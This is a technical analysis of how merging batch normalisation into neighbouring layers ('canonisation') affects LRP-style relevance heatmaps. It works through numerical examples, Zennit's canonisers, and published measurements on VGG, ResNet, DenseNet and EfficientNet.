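For example, if a channel has a mean of 4, a variance of 4, a factor of 1 and an offset of 3, then (ignoring $\delta$) its scale is 0.5 and its shift is $3 - 0.5 \cdot 4 = 1$. A filter with weights 2 and −1 and no bias becomes one with weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 1. All positions in a channel share a scale and shift, so the merged layer is still a convolution with filters of the same size.

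*Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) describes every propagation method by how it divides the network into parts and how it sends relevance back through each part. Merging BN changes the division but not the propagation rules.

### A negative scale

For example, a neuron in the convolution might have input activations of 2 and 1, weights of 1 and −3, and no bias. Its sum is $2 - 3 = -1$. BN multiplies this by −2, so the output is 2. The ReLU leaves it unchanged, and we assume its relevance is also 2.

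In the first case, BN stays in place and passes its relevance through unchanged, so the convolution has a relevance of 2 to distribute. Its inputs contribute 2 and −3. The z-plus rule keeps only the positive contribution, so the inputs receive (2, 0).

After merging, the neuron's weights are −2 and 6 and its contributions are −4 and 6, so the z-plus rule assigns relevance (0, 2). All of the relevance has moved from the first input to the second.

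The merged version gives the sensible explanation. If we set the first input to zero, the output rises from 2 to 6, so that input was lowering the output. If we set the second input to zero instead, BN outputs −4 and the ReLU turns this into 0, so that input was raising the output. Without merging, the z-plus rule assigns relevance to inputs that increase the convolution's sum. BN reverses the sign of that sum, so the rule wrongly assigns the relevance to the first input.

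### A shift

A shift has a milder effect. If both activations are 1, the weights are 2 and −1, and BN adds 1, then the convolution outputs 1 and BN outputs 2. We again take the final output as the relevance.

If BN passes relevance through, the first input has the only positive contribution and receives all the relevance, giving (2, 0). After merging, the neuron has a bias of 1, and the z-plus denominator becomes $2 + 1 = 3$. The first input receives $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 2 = 1.33$, the second receives nothing, and the remaining 0.67 goes to the bias.

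The other rules respond to the two examples differently:

| Rule | Scale of −2, passed through | Scale of −2, merged | Shift of 1, passed through | Shift of 1, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (−4, 6) | (−4, 6) | (4, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) | (4, −2) | (2.67, −2) |
| z-plus | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (1.33, 0) |

The negative scale does not affect LRP-0, because the sign change cancels in the ratio of a contribution to the sum. Under the alpha-beta rule, it swaps the positive and negative contributions, so both inputs' relevances change sign. The shift affects LRP-0 here, even though LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network. That equivalence requires the denominators to include every bias, and a BN layer that passes relevance through omits its shift from them.

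In the shift example, the first input loses relevance but is still the only input that receives any. The effect on a whole heatmap can be larger, because the bias takes a different share of the relevance at each position. Suppose BN adds 1 to a channel. Where the channel's filter lies over the object, its contributions are all positive and sum to 3, so the output is 4. Over the background they sum to 0.1, so the output is 1.1. If the relevance at each position equals the output, passing it through BN unchanged sends 4 units to the object and 1.1 to the background, so the background gets 22% of the total. After merging, the z-plus rule sends 3 units to the object and 0.1 to the background, so the background gets 3%.

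In this example, the channel is active over the background almost entirely because of the constant that BN adds. Merging lets the z-plus rule assign that part of the activation to the bias instead of to pixels. This suggests one way merging could make heatmaps concentrate on objects, but only if the rule's denominator includes the bias. Otherwise, merging a shift does not change the z-plus attributions.

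### When merging changes nothing

Merging has no effect on a channel under the z-plus rule if the channel's scale is positive, its shift is zero, and BN passes relevance through. Merging then multiplies every contribution and the bias by the same factor $s_k$, which cancels as it did when we rescaled a neuron's weights in the previous section. The same holds for LRP-0, gamma and alpha-beta.

Negative shifts often don't affect the attributions either. Convolutions before BN usually have no bias, since subtracting the mean would remove it. With a positive scale, the merged bias is then the shift $t_k$, which the z-plus rule ignores if it is negative. For a convolution without a bias, merging therefore changes the attributions only in channels with a negative scale or a positive shift.

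Positive shifts are probably more common than negative scales. BN's learned factor normally starts at 1, so a scale is negative only if training pushes the factor below zero. The shift is nonzero unless the learned offset happens to equal $s_k \mu_k$.

### What unmerged BN does to relevance

These examples assume that an unmerged BN layer passes relevance through. Software may not do this, and its treatment of the layer determines the baseline in any test of canonisation.

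Pahde and colleagues computed their explanations with Zennit, a Python library that uses PyTorch's ordinary gradient computation but replaces the gradient of individual layers with a relevance rule. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a layer without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient. BN's gradient is its scale, so an unmerged BN layer without a rule multiplies the relevance by $s_k$. iNNvestigate, the library that Alber uses for his examples, also defaults to the ordinary gradient.

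A further option is to give BN a relevance rule of its own, for example LRP-0 or epsilon. BN has one input per output, so LRP-0 gives the convolution the share

$$\frac{s_k z_k}{s_k z_k + t_k}$$

and leaves the rest with the shift. Applying the z-plus rule to the convolution after each of these treatments gives:

| Treatment of BN | Scale of −2 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance passed through | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
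| Ordinary gradient | (−4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| LRP-0 for BN | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| BN merged into the convolution | (0, 2) | (1.33, 0) |

None of the alternatives reproduces the merged result in either example. With the negative scale, they all assign relevance to the first input, because the z-plus rule uses the contributions as they were before BN reversed their sign. With the shift, LRP-0 accounts for the added constant, but relative to the convolution's net sum of 1 instead of its positive contributions, which total 2. The constant therefore absorbs half of the relevance, compared with a third in the merged layer.

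A separate rule for BN works better if the convolution also uses LRP-0. Every bias is then included in a denominator, the explanation equals gradient times input, and merging the layers cannot change it. However, this option can be numerically unstable. If the convolution contributes −9 after scaling and the shift is 10, the output is 1, and LRP-0 assigns the convolution −9 times the output's relevance.

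The ordinary gradient is in principle the worst treatment, because it does not conserve relevance and gives more weight to channels with large scales. If one channel has a scale of 2 and another a scale of 0.5, the first passes on four times as much of its relevance as the second, although the outputs already reflect the scale. These factors multiply from layer to layer. Dividing the finished heatmap by a single number, as Pahde and colleagues do before scoring, cannot remove differences between channels.

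Zennit's guide does not make clear how its built-in composites treat unmerged BN. It describes rules for activations, sums and average pooling, but none for BN. It also shows how a user can add a rule that passes relevance through BN, which would be unnecessary if the composite already had one. Both points suggest that the composites use the ordinary gradient for BN. However, the guide's simplified sample code for EpsilonPlus omits at least one rule that the text attributes to the composite, so the evidence is not conclusive.

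This ambiguity affects how much of the improvement can be attributed to merging. If the baseline passes relevance through, any improvement comes from handling negative scales and shifts correctly. If the baseline uses the ordinary gradient, part of the improvement comes from removing the extra factors $s_k$, which passing relevance through BN would also have done without rewriting the network.

### How Zennit rewrites a network

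Zennit does this merging with components it calls canonisers, which change the network only while Zennit computes explanations. According to Zennit's *Writing Custom Canonizers*, a canoniser first searches the network for places to change and makes a separate copy of itself for each. Each copy stores what it needs to undo its change, alters the network, and restores the original afterwards. If the user supplies a canoniser with a composite, Zennit applies the canoniser before attaching the rules, so the rules apply to the rewritten layers.

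The BN canoniser writes the merged weights and bias into the convolution. It keeps the BN layer but resets it to a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so that the layer returns its input unchanged. Using the ordinary gradient for this layer then gives the same result as passing relevance through it unchanged, so the uncertainty about unmerged BN affects only the baseline.

The reset was not quite exact in earlier code. *Densenet canonizations*, a pull request to Zennit on GitHub, points out that the canoniser left the constant $\delta$ in place, although it must be zero for the two networks to match exactly. With PyTorch's default of $\delta = 0.00001$, a reset BN layer multiplies its input by about 0.999995, an error that should be too small to see in a heatmap.

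The standard canoniser lists the network's layers in the order the code defines them and looks for a BN layer next to a linear one. This works for VGG. If a network's code defines layers in a different order from the one in which it runs them, the search could pair the wrong layers. Zennit also offers a second canoniser, for which the user names each pair. Both canonisers change the weights only temporarily, but anyone who saves the model while a canoniser is active saves the merged weights.

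Merging moves BN's shift into the convolution's bias, which absorbs some of the relevance, as in the example above. Zennit's guide shows how to make a rule ignore the bias, but merging then no longer corrects for shifts.

Some of what Zennit calls canonisers change the function, so they are not canonisers in the sense used here. The worked example in Zennit's instructions replaces every ReLU with a softplus so that second derivatives exist. With the example's setting, the softplus outputs 0.07 at zero, where the ReLU outputs 0. According to the instructions, if the output changes, the attribution explains the modified function.

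When an architecture causes problems, the same instructions recommend trying a new composite first. They recommend writing a canoniser only if existing rules cannot handle the layers as they stand, for example when linear layers are consecutive, and writing a new rule only as a last resort.

### Skip connections

ResNet (short for "residual network") needs a second rewrite because each block adds a correction $r$, the residual, to its input $x$ and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(r + x)$. The path that carries $x$ around the block's convolutions is called a skip connection.

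Zennit attaches rules to PyTorch modules, the named components of a model. In the standard ResNet code, the addition is written as a plus sign inside a block rather than as a module, so Zennit cannot attach a rule to it. Relevance therefore passes through the addition according to the ordinary gradient. The gradient of a sum is 1 for both of its terms, so each path receives a full copy of the relevance.

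Suppose the two paths contribute 3 and 1 to a sum of 4, and the sum has a relevance of 4. Copying gives each path 4, for a total of 8. If both paths conserve relevance from there on, the total doubles in every block. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so the pixels would receive 256 times the original score. Rescaling the heatmap removes this factor, but the relevance is still wrongly split equally between the paths, regardless of what they contributed.

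Zennit's canoniser for ResNet merges the BN layers and replaces each addition with an explicit sum module. The built-in LRP composites then divide the relevance in proportion to the two values being added, so the paths in the example receive 3 and 1. The canoniser again leaves the predictions unchanged.

When relevance is divided proportionally, the z-plus rule can assign negative relevance to an input that raised the convolution's output. This happens because the correction $r$ comes from a BN layer with no ReLU after it, so it can be negative. Suppose the inputs to a merged convolution contribute 2 and −5, so that $r = -3$, and the skip connection carries 4. The sum is 1, and if its relevance is also 1, the convolution receives −3 and the skip connection 4. The z-plus rule distributes relevance only among positive contributions, so the input that contributed 2 gets all of the −3 and the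 input that contributed −5 gets nothing. Canonising ResNet allows the rules to be applied to the addition, but z-plus is still unsuitable for a convolution with a negative output.

Pahde and colleagues mention the canoniser for skip connections but do not state whether they also used it in the condition without canonisation. If they did, their ResNet comparison isolates the effect of merging BN; otherwise, it combines the effects of two corrections. VGG has no skip connections, so its results are easier to interpret.

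### Early comparisons by eye

*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) tested merging on small networks. Its baseline bypassed BN, which is the same as passing relevance through. The experiments used the z-plus rule in the inner layers and the box rule at the pixels. They included positive biases in the denominator, so both negative scales and positive shifts could affect the heatmaps.

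They judged the results by eye. The clearest gains came on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a network of seven convolutional layers, each followed directly by BN. Merging increased the contrast between the object and the background. The baseline was already good where the background was uniform and very different in colour from the object, so merging could improve little there. The baseline did poorly on varied backgrounds, as in pictures of a frog, a horse and a deer, and merging helped a great deal.

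On MNIST's handwritten digits, a convolutional network's heatmaps were nearly the same with and without merging. Merging mainly reduced the relevance inside the empty loops of digits such as 0 and 9. One would expect this if merging removes the relevance that comes from a constant shift, but Guillemot and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Fully connected networks trained on MNIST gave a different result. A network trained without BN produced good heatmaps, but those trained with BN produced poor ones that highlighted the whole centre of the image, whether or not BN was merged. The networks had similar accuracy, between 97.4% and 98.3%, so poor classification does not explain the difference. Guillemot and colleagues suggest that the cause may be MNIST, because its digits always appear in the same place.

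The failure is informative because merging BN into the next layer turns one of these networks into a plain fully connected network with the same architecture as the one that gave good heatmaps. The rules can handle every layer that remains, and the two networks differ only in their weights and biases. Removing an awkward component through canonisation therefore does not guarantee that the rules will work well on weights trained with that component in place.

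The criterion in this study was also weak. Guillemot and colleagues expected a good heatmap to mark the pixels a human would look at, with the object's outlines in strong colour and the background blank. If a network relies on the background to recognise a ship or a plane, a correct explanation would fail this test. They leave a numerical measure of heatmap accuracy to future work.

### Measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet

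Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin (2022), in *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability Via Model Canonization*, note that researchers had previously examined the benefits of canonisation only qualitatively. They tested it quantitatively on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with BN and report that it improves rule-based attributions for both.

Pahde and colleagues ran a larger test on pretrained networks, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They used up to 640 images from each of 50 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a second dataset, Pascal VOC, which contains photographs with annotated objects. They explained the networks' predictions with Excitation Backprop, EpsilonPlus and Alpha2-Beta1, each with and without canonisation, and computed the six scores described in the first section.

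The canonised and original networks compute the same function, so they give the same class score for an image with blurred regions. Canonisation can therefore change the faithfulness score only by changing the order in which the heatmap ranks the regions.

For EpsilonPlus on ImageNet, the localisation and faithfulness scores were:

| Network | Score | Without canonisation | With canonisation |
|---|---|---|---|
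| VGG-16 | Relevance mass accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| VGG-16 | Faithfulness (AOPC) | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | Relevance mass accuracy | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | Faithfulness (AOPC) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On VGG-16, the share of relevance outside the object's bounding box fell by about a fifth, from 36% to 29%, and faithfulness rose by about 8%. These gains are moderate, but canonisation requires no retraining and almost no computation. The changes are far smaller than the complete reversal in the example with a negative scale, which is consistent with most channels having a positive scale.

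The absolute localisation scores are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the bounding boxes, because a heatmap that spreads its relevance evenly over the image has a mass accuracy equal to the share of the image that the box covers. If the boxes cover half of the image on average, a score of 0.64 is only 0.14 above that of an even heatmap, and a rise to 0.71 increases this margin by half. The difference between the conditions is more meaningful than either score alone, because the boxes are the same in both.

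On ResNet-18, the relevance outside the box fell from 35% to 31%, but faithfulness was unchanged to two decimal places. These results are compatible because mass accuracy depends on how much relevance each pixel has, whereas region perturbation uses only the order of the regions. In the earlier example of a channel with a shift of 1, merging raises the object's share of the relevance from 78% to 97%. The object ranks above the background before and after merging, so region perturbation would blur the two areas in the same order and give the same AOPC.

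For ResNet-18, the evidence supports the claim that canonisation places more relevance on the object, but not that it better identifies which regions the prediction depends on. Someone checking the heatmap to see whether the network attends to the object will notice this increase, but canonisation gives no measurable help on this network in finding which part of the image to alter to change the prediction.

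With EpsilonPlus, all of the difference between the original and canonised VGG-16 comes from layers that use the z-plus rule. BN follows only the convolutions, so the fully connected layers, which use the epsilon rule, are the same in both models. ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, so EpsilonPlus and Excitation Backprop apply the same rules to almost the whole network, and the choice between them matters less than it does for VGG-16, which has three.

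The VGG-16 figures are the cleaner evidence for merging BN because the network has no skip connections, but the size of the benefit still depends on how the baseline handled unmerged BN. A third condition, in which BN stays in place and explicitly passes relevance through, would separate the effect of merging from the effect of removing the factors $s_k$. Guillemot and colleagues include this baseline, and their comparisons still favour merging on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the gain does not come only from removing these factors. However, their comparisons are less rigorous because they lack a numerical score.

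The two quantitative tests are also not independent, since Lapuschkin is an author of both and both come from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. Pahde and colleagues tested pretrained networks, so their figures describe particular sets of weights. Another training run could leave VGG-16 with different numbers of negative scales and positive shifts, and merging would then change its heatmaps by a different amount.

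## Batch normalisation before the activation: DenseNet

In DenseNet, another family of image classifiers, each block takes the stacked output channels of many earlier blocks and applies BN, a ReLU and a convolution, in that order. The convolution before a BN layer is therefore usually in another block, and merging the two, as is done for VGG and ResNet, would change the network's function.

### Why BN cannot merge backwards

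Suppose two later blocks read the same channel, and the first block's BN doubles it while the second block's BN halves it. Merging the factor of 2 into the convolution that produced the channel would also double the second block's input, so no single set of weights in that convolution works for both blocks.

A reply in the GitHub thread *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision* gives a Zennit user this reason. It adds that LRP does not work correctly on DenseNet without canonisers, and suggests applying the epsilon rule to BN as a stopgap that gives slightly better heatmaps.

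Merging forwards avoids the conflict, because each block's BN feeds only that block's convolution. However, the ReLU between them prevents a direct merge. A positive scale can move past a ReLU, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(sx) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, but a shift cannot, because it changes which inputs the ReLU sets to zero.

### A ReLU with a threshold

Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping BN and the ReLU, and changing the ReLU so that the result stays the same. As before, write BN for one channel as $\mathrm{BN}(x) = sx + t$. It outputs zero at

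$$z = -\frac{t}{s} = \mu - \frac{h}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the channel's mean and $h$ its learned offset. (The letter $z$ is theirs, and has nothing to do with the weighted sums $z_k$.) BN is then $s(x - z)$, and the sign of the scale decides which side of $z$ survives the ReLU.

If $s$ is positive, BN's output is positive for $x > z$, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x)) = s\,(\max(x, z) - z) = \mathrm{BN}(\max(x, z))$$

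If $s$ is negative, BN's output is positive for $x < z$, and the same step gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x)) = s\,(\min(x, z) - z) = \mathrm{BN}(\min(x, z))$$

The new activation function, which comes before BN, is therefore $\max(x, z)$ or $\min(x, z)$. It outputs $x$ if the original ReLU would have been active and $z$ otherwise. BN then maps $z$ to zero, which is what the original ReLU would have output.

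For negative scales Pahde and colleagues print a different condition. In both the preprint and the published version, $x$ passes if $x < -z$. A channel with mean 1, variance 1, a BN weight of −2 and a BN bias of 4 shows that this is a mistake. Ignoring the small constant $\delta$, BN computes $-2(x - 1) + 4 = -2x + 6$, which is zero at $z = 3$. The two conditions give:

| $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x))$ | Swapped, $x$ passes if $x < 3$ | Swapped, $x$ passes if $x < -3$ |
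|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The printed condition gives the wrong output for every $x$ from −3 up to 3. It is correct in general only if $z = 0$.

If the code had the same error, the measurements below would be in doubt, because the rewritten network would compute a different function in every channel with a negative scale. The attributions would then explain that function instead of the original, a problem noted in Zennit's instructions. Galip Ümit Yolcu, who co-wrote the paper, submitted DenseNet canonisers to Zennit in a GitHub pull request, but his summary describes the new activation only as a function of BN's parameters. A misprint seems more likely than a bug, since a bug would change the predictions and anyone comparing the two networks' outputs would notice.

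### Merging into the next convolution

After the swap, BN sits directly in front of the convolution. Let $x_j$ now be the output of the new activation in channel $j$. A neuron $k$ in the convolution computes

$$\sum_j w_{jk}(s_j x_j + t_j) + b_k = \sum_j (w_{jk} s_j)\, x_j + \Big(b_k + \sum_j w_{jk} t_j\Big)$$

so the merged weights are $w_{jk} s_j$ and the merged bias is $b_k + \sum_j w_{jk} t_j$. In VGG, all of a neuron's weights share one scale, that of its own output channel. Here each weight gets the scale of the channel it reads.

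This changes how merging affects relevance, so that only the shifts matter. If the shifts are zero, neuron $k$ receives the contribution $w_{jk} s_j x_j$ from channel $j$ with or without merging. Merging then does not change the attributions under any rule that divides by sums of contributions, even for a negative scale, provided unmerged BN passes relevance through.

In the example channel, if $x = 2$ and the convolution has a single weight of 1, the output is 2. If BN passes relevance through, $x$ receives all of it. After merging, $x$ contributes −4 and the bias is 6, so the z-plus rule assigns $x$ no relevance. This is the better result because raising $x$ lowers the output.

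The swap can also make an attribution worse. Suppose BN subtracts 3 from each of two channels, whose values are 5 and 1, and the convolution adds the results. The original ReLU outputs 2 and 0, and the z-plus rule assigns the convolution's relevance of 2 entirely to the first channel. In the rewritten network, the ReLU's threshold is 3, so the activations are 5 and 3, and the merged bias is −6. The sum is still 2, but the z-plus rule leaves out the negative bias and divides the relevance in the ratio 5 to 3, so the second channel receives 0.75 even though it was inactive in the original network.

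An ordinary ReLU can pass relevance through unchanged because an inactive neuron outputs zero, contributes nothing to the next layer and so receives no relevance. The thresholded version outputs $z$ when inactive, so an inactive neuron can still receive relevance. Blocking this relevance at the activation would lose it (0.75 of 2 here). Yolcu's canoniser changes both the forward and backward passes of the ReLU, possibly for this purpose, but he does not explain the backward change in his summary.

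So the algebra guarantees equal predictions and leaves open whether the explanations improve.

### Padding at the image border

Many convolutions pad their input with zeros so that the filter can also cover positions at the border. The padding comes after BN, so the zeros never receive BN's shift. Near the border, the filter covers some of these zeros, and its output therefore includes less of the shift than in the middle. A single bias per channel cannot reproduce this difference because it adds the same value at every position.

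Pahde and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BN layer that adds 1 to everything, a 2-by-2 filter of ones without a bias, and one ring of zero padding. The input is

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 \\ 3 & 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

BN raises every value by 1, and the padding then puts zeros around the result. Sliding the filter over this gives a 4-by-4 output. Each output value splits into a part that depends on $x$ and a part that comes from the shift, as three of the 16 positions show:

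| Filter position | Real values covered | Output | Part from $x$ | Part from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left corner | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Top edge, next to that corner | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle, diagonally in from that corner | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The parts from the shift together form the merged bias, a 4-by-4 map. It is 1 in the corners, 2 along the edges and 4 in the middle, where the filter covers four real values. The formula from the previous subsection would put 4 everywhere, so the top left corner of the output would be 5 instead of 2.

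The heatmap would also be less accurate. With the correct map, the z-plus rule assigns half of the top left corner's relevance to the bias. With a constant bias of 4, it would assign four fifths to the bias, and the pixels in the corner would wrongly lose most of their relevance.

The map does not depend on the image's content, only on its size. One can compute it by filling a feature map with the shift and sending it through the original convolution. Ordinary convolutional layers have no parameter for such a map, so Yolcu's canoniser adds it to the layer's output. (If a layer pads with a value other than zero, one must also divide that value by the channel's scale.)

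### Canonising the whole network

In torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models, each DenseNet block applies BN, ReLU and convolution in that order, twice. The first BN takes the stacked channels as input and has to merge forwards. The second BN directly follows a convolution whose output goes to no other layer, so it can merge either backwards, as in VGG, or forwards over the ReLU.

Yolcu wrote a canoniser for each option. He reports on GitHub that both remove the artefacts from the heatmaps, but that merging backwards where possible "seems to be better quantitatively", though he gives no figures. The two rewritten networks compute the same function and have no BN left, but their explanations evidently differ, so DenseNet has more than one canonical form.

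Merging the second BN backwards also has a practical advantage, because the blocks then never need a bias map. In torchvision's code, the first convolution of a block uses a 1-by-1 filter and needs no padding, while the second uses a padded 3-by-3 filter. Pahde and colleagues mention backward merging only for the BN layer at the start of the network, which suggests that they measured the other option.

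The network ends with BN, a ReLU, average pooling over all positions, and the layer that computes the class scores. Scaling and shifting values before averaging them gives the same result as doing so afterwards, so BN can move past the pooling and merge into that last layer.

Zennit's standard canoniser pairs layers by their order in the code, so in DenseNet it could pair one block's last convolution with the next block's first BN. Yolcu added a check that the numbers of channels match. The last ReLU and the pooling in torchvision's DenseNet are not modules, so another canoniser has to turn them into modules first. Zennit's list of canonisers contains none for a thresholded ReLU.

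### Measurements on DenseNet-121

Pahde and colleagues gave DenseNet-121 the same test on ImageNet as VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Each cell shows the score without and then with canonisation:

| Score | Excitation Backprop | EpsilonPlus | Alpha2-Beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (AOPC), higher is better | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |
| Relevance rank accuracy, higher is better | 0.58 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
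| Relevance mass accuracy, higher is better | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.81 |
| Average sensitivity, lower is better | 0.57 → 0.17 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| Sparseness, higher is better | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.82 → 0.81 |
| Random logit test, lower is better | 0.75 → 0.89 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.44 |

Canonisation raises faithfulness much more on DenseNet than on VGG-16, where EpsilonPlus gained 0.03 and the other two methods gained 0.01 each. Excitation Backprop's score doubles. Canonisation can change the faithfulness score only by reordering the regions, so the original ranking must have been poor.

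Canonisation also makes the choice of rules less important for faithfulness. The three methods' scores range from 0.15 to 0.26 before canonisation and from 0.31 to 0.33 after it. The gap between Excitation Backprop and EpsilonPlus before canonisation is odd, because the two methods' rules differ only in DenseNet's single fully connected layer. Canonisation merges the network's last BN into that layer, which may partly explain the gap.

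Canonisation also makes DenseNet's heatmaps much less sensitive to small perturbations of the image. For EpsilonPlus, sensitivity drops from 0.63 to 0.19, close to the 0.21 of the canonised VGG-16, and maximum sensitivity drops from 1.23 to 0.21. Without canonisation, these perturbations changed DenseNet's heatmaps far more than VGG's.

### Sparse heatmaps in the wrong place

Sparseness is one of the two scores that get worse. Pahde and colleagues explain that many of the original DenseNet heatmaps concentrate on small groups of pixels, which raises their sparseness score. Even a heatmap with all its relevance on one irrelevant pixel would be almost perfectly sparse. The low faithfulness of the original heatmaps shows that the model does not rely on the pixels they highlight.

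The larger DenseNet-161 provides the clearest case. The same scores for Excitation Backprop, on both ImageNet and Pascal VOC, are:

| Network and data | Faithfulness (AOPC) | Rank accuracy | Average sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.17 | 0.86 → 0.61 |
| DenseNet-121, Pascal VOC | 0.11 → 0.25 | 0.28 → 0.48 | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
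| DenseNet-161, Pascal VOC | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.17 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.19 | 0.80 → 0.58 |

On ImageNet, heatmaps for the original DenseNet-161 have the highest sparseness of any combination of network and method in the study, and one of the lowest faithfulness scores. Only 25% of their relevance lies inside the object's bounding box, compared with 71% after canonisation. Unless the boxes cover less than a quarter of the image on average, a uniform heatmap would place more of its relevance inside them than the original does.

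The explanation fits Excitation Backprop better than the other two methods. For EpsilonPlus on ImageNet, sparseness falls by 0.01 on DenseNet-121 and rises by 0.02 on DenseNet-161, while faithfulness rises by 0.07 on both, so the heatmaps improved with little change in how concentrated they were. Excitation Backprop also shows the effect on ResNet-50, where its sparseness falls from 0.72 to 0.64 as its faithfulness rises from 0.24 to 0.36.

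Pascal VOC is a useful check because most objects in ImageNet photographs are near the centre, so a heatmap that always marks the centre would localise them fairly well. VOC images lack this bias, and their masks follow the objects' outlines, which helps to explain the lower localisation scores. Canonisation improves faithfulness, localisation and sensitivity for all three methods on both DenseNets, but the gains for EpsilonPlus are modest. On DenseNet-121, its rank accuracy rises from 0.39 to 0.44, and its sensitivity falls only from 0.63 to 0.50.

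The random logit test gives less consistent results. On ImageNet, the similarity between explanations for different classes rises for all three methods, which Pahde and colleagues attribute to a stronger focus on the object. On MS COCO, another dataset of photographs with annotated objects, DenseNet-121's localisation also improves, but similarity falls for all three methods, for example from 0.61 to 0.48 for EpsilonPlus. A stronger focus on the object therefore does not always make the explanations more alike.

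### How much of the gain comes from merging

The baseline probably contributes to the size of these gains. If unmerged BN uses its ordinary gradient, it multiplies relevance by its scale, and in DenseNet each channel's relevance passes back through many BN layers with different scales. A few large factors could then dominate the heatmap and produce the small groups of pixels that Pahde and colleagues describe, although they did not test this explanation.

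The final pooling layer is another possible source of the improvement in localisation. Suppose it averages two positions with activations of 3 and 1, and its output has a relevance of 2. Zennit's rule for average pooling would send 1.5 and 0.5 to the two positions, but the ordinary gradient sends 1 to each, so the heatmap loses information about where the object is. Zennit can apply its rule only once a canoniser has turned the pooling into a module. Pahde and colleagues note that DenseNet needs an additional canoniser for its skip connections, but they do not specify whether they applied any such canoniser to the original network. If they did not, some of the improvement comes from the pooling layer rather than BN.

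One could measure how much merging adds by running the original network with explicit pooling and the epsilon rule on BN, the stopgap suggested on GitHub. Still, the evidence that canonisation as a whole helps is stronger for DenseNet than for VGG or ResNet, because the gains in faithfulness, localisation and sensitivity appear across two networks, three methods and both ImageNet and Pascal VOC.

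## When the choice of rule outweighs the canonical form: EfficientNet and VGG-13

EfficientNet is easier to canonise than DenseNet because BN directly follows its convolutions and merges into them, as in VGG. But the results are less favourable. On EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in the family, canonisation improves the heatmaps under one composite and worsens them under another.

### Gates and smooth activations

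EfficientNet contains squeeze-and-excitation modules, which multiply all values in a channel by that channel's gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the image. To compute the gates, a module averages each channel over all positions, feeds the averages through two small layers, and applies a sigmoid.

Suppose a channel has the value 4 at some position and its gate is 0.5, so the output there is 2. The value and the gate both depend on the image, and the rules for weighted sums do not cover their product. Pahde and colleagues use the signal-takes-it-all rule, which treats the gate as a fixed weight and assigns all the relevance to the value. If the output has a relevance of 2, the value receives 2 and the gate receives none, so the total relevance is conserved. With the ordinary gradient, the value would receive $0.5 \cdot 2 = 1$ and the gate $4 \cdot 2 = 8$.

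The drawback is that the heatmap omits whatever set the gate. For example, grass in the background might raise the gate of a channel that responds to horses. Blurring the grass would then lower the score for "horse", but the grass gets no relevance for this effect. The modules contain no BN, so merging does not affect this problem.

EfficientNet also replaces the ReLU with the SiLU activation, $z\,\sigma(z)$, which is smooth and slightly negative for negative inputs. According to Zennit's guide, its LRP composites pass relevance through activations unchanged, while its Excitation Backprop composite uses the activation's ordinary gradient. The two treatments agree for a ReLU, but the slope of SiLU is 0.07 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 1.09 at 2, so Excitation Backprop rescales relevance at every activation. This probably explains why Excitation Backprop and EpsilonPlus produce such different heatmaps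 on EfficientNet, although both use the z-plus rule in every convolution.

### One network, opposite results

On ImageNet, Pahde and colleagues report these scores for EfficientNet-B0, without and then with canonisation:

| Score | Excitation Backprop | EpsilonPlus | Alpha2-Beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (AOPC), higher is better | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| Relevance rank accuracy, higher is better | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.65 |
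| Relevance mass accuracy, higher is better | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| Sparseness, higher is better | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.77 |
| Average sensitivity, lower is better | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Random logit test, lower is better | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.51 |

Under EpsilonPlus, canonisation moves a tenth of all relevance into the object's bounding box and slightly improves faithfulness. Under Alpha2-Beta1, it reduces faithfulness by almost a third and worsens both localisation scores. Both cases use the same network, images and merged weights, so the difference must come from the rules.

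The paper's text lists Alpha2-Beta1 on this network as the exception to the general improvement in localisation. It omits a second exception, Excitation Backprop, whose localisation falls by 0.06 and 0.07 while its faithfulness rises. Its original heatmap therefore put more relevance on the object but was worse at ranking the regions that affect the score.

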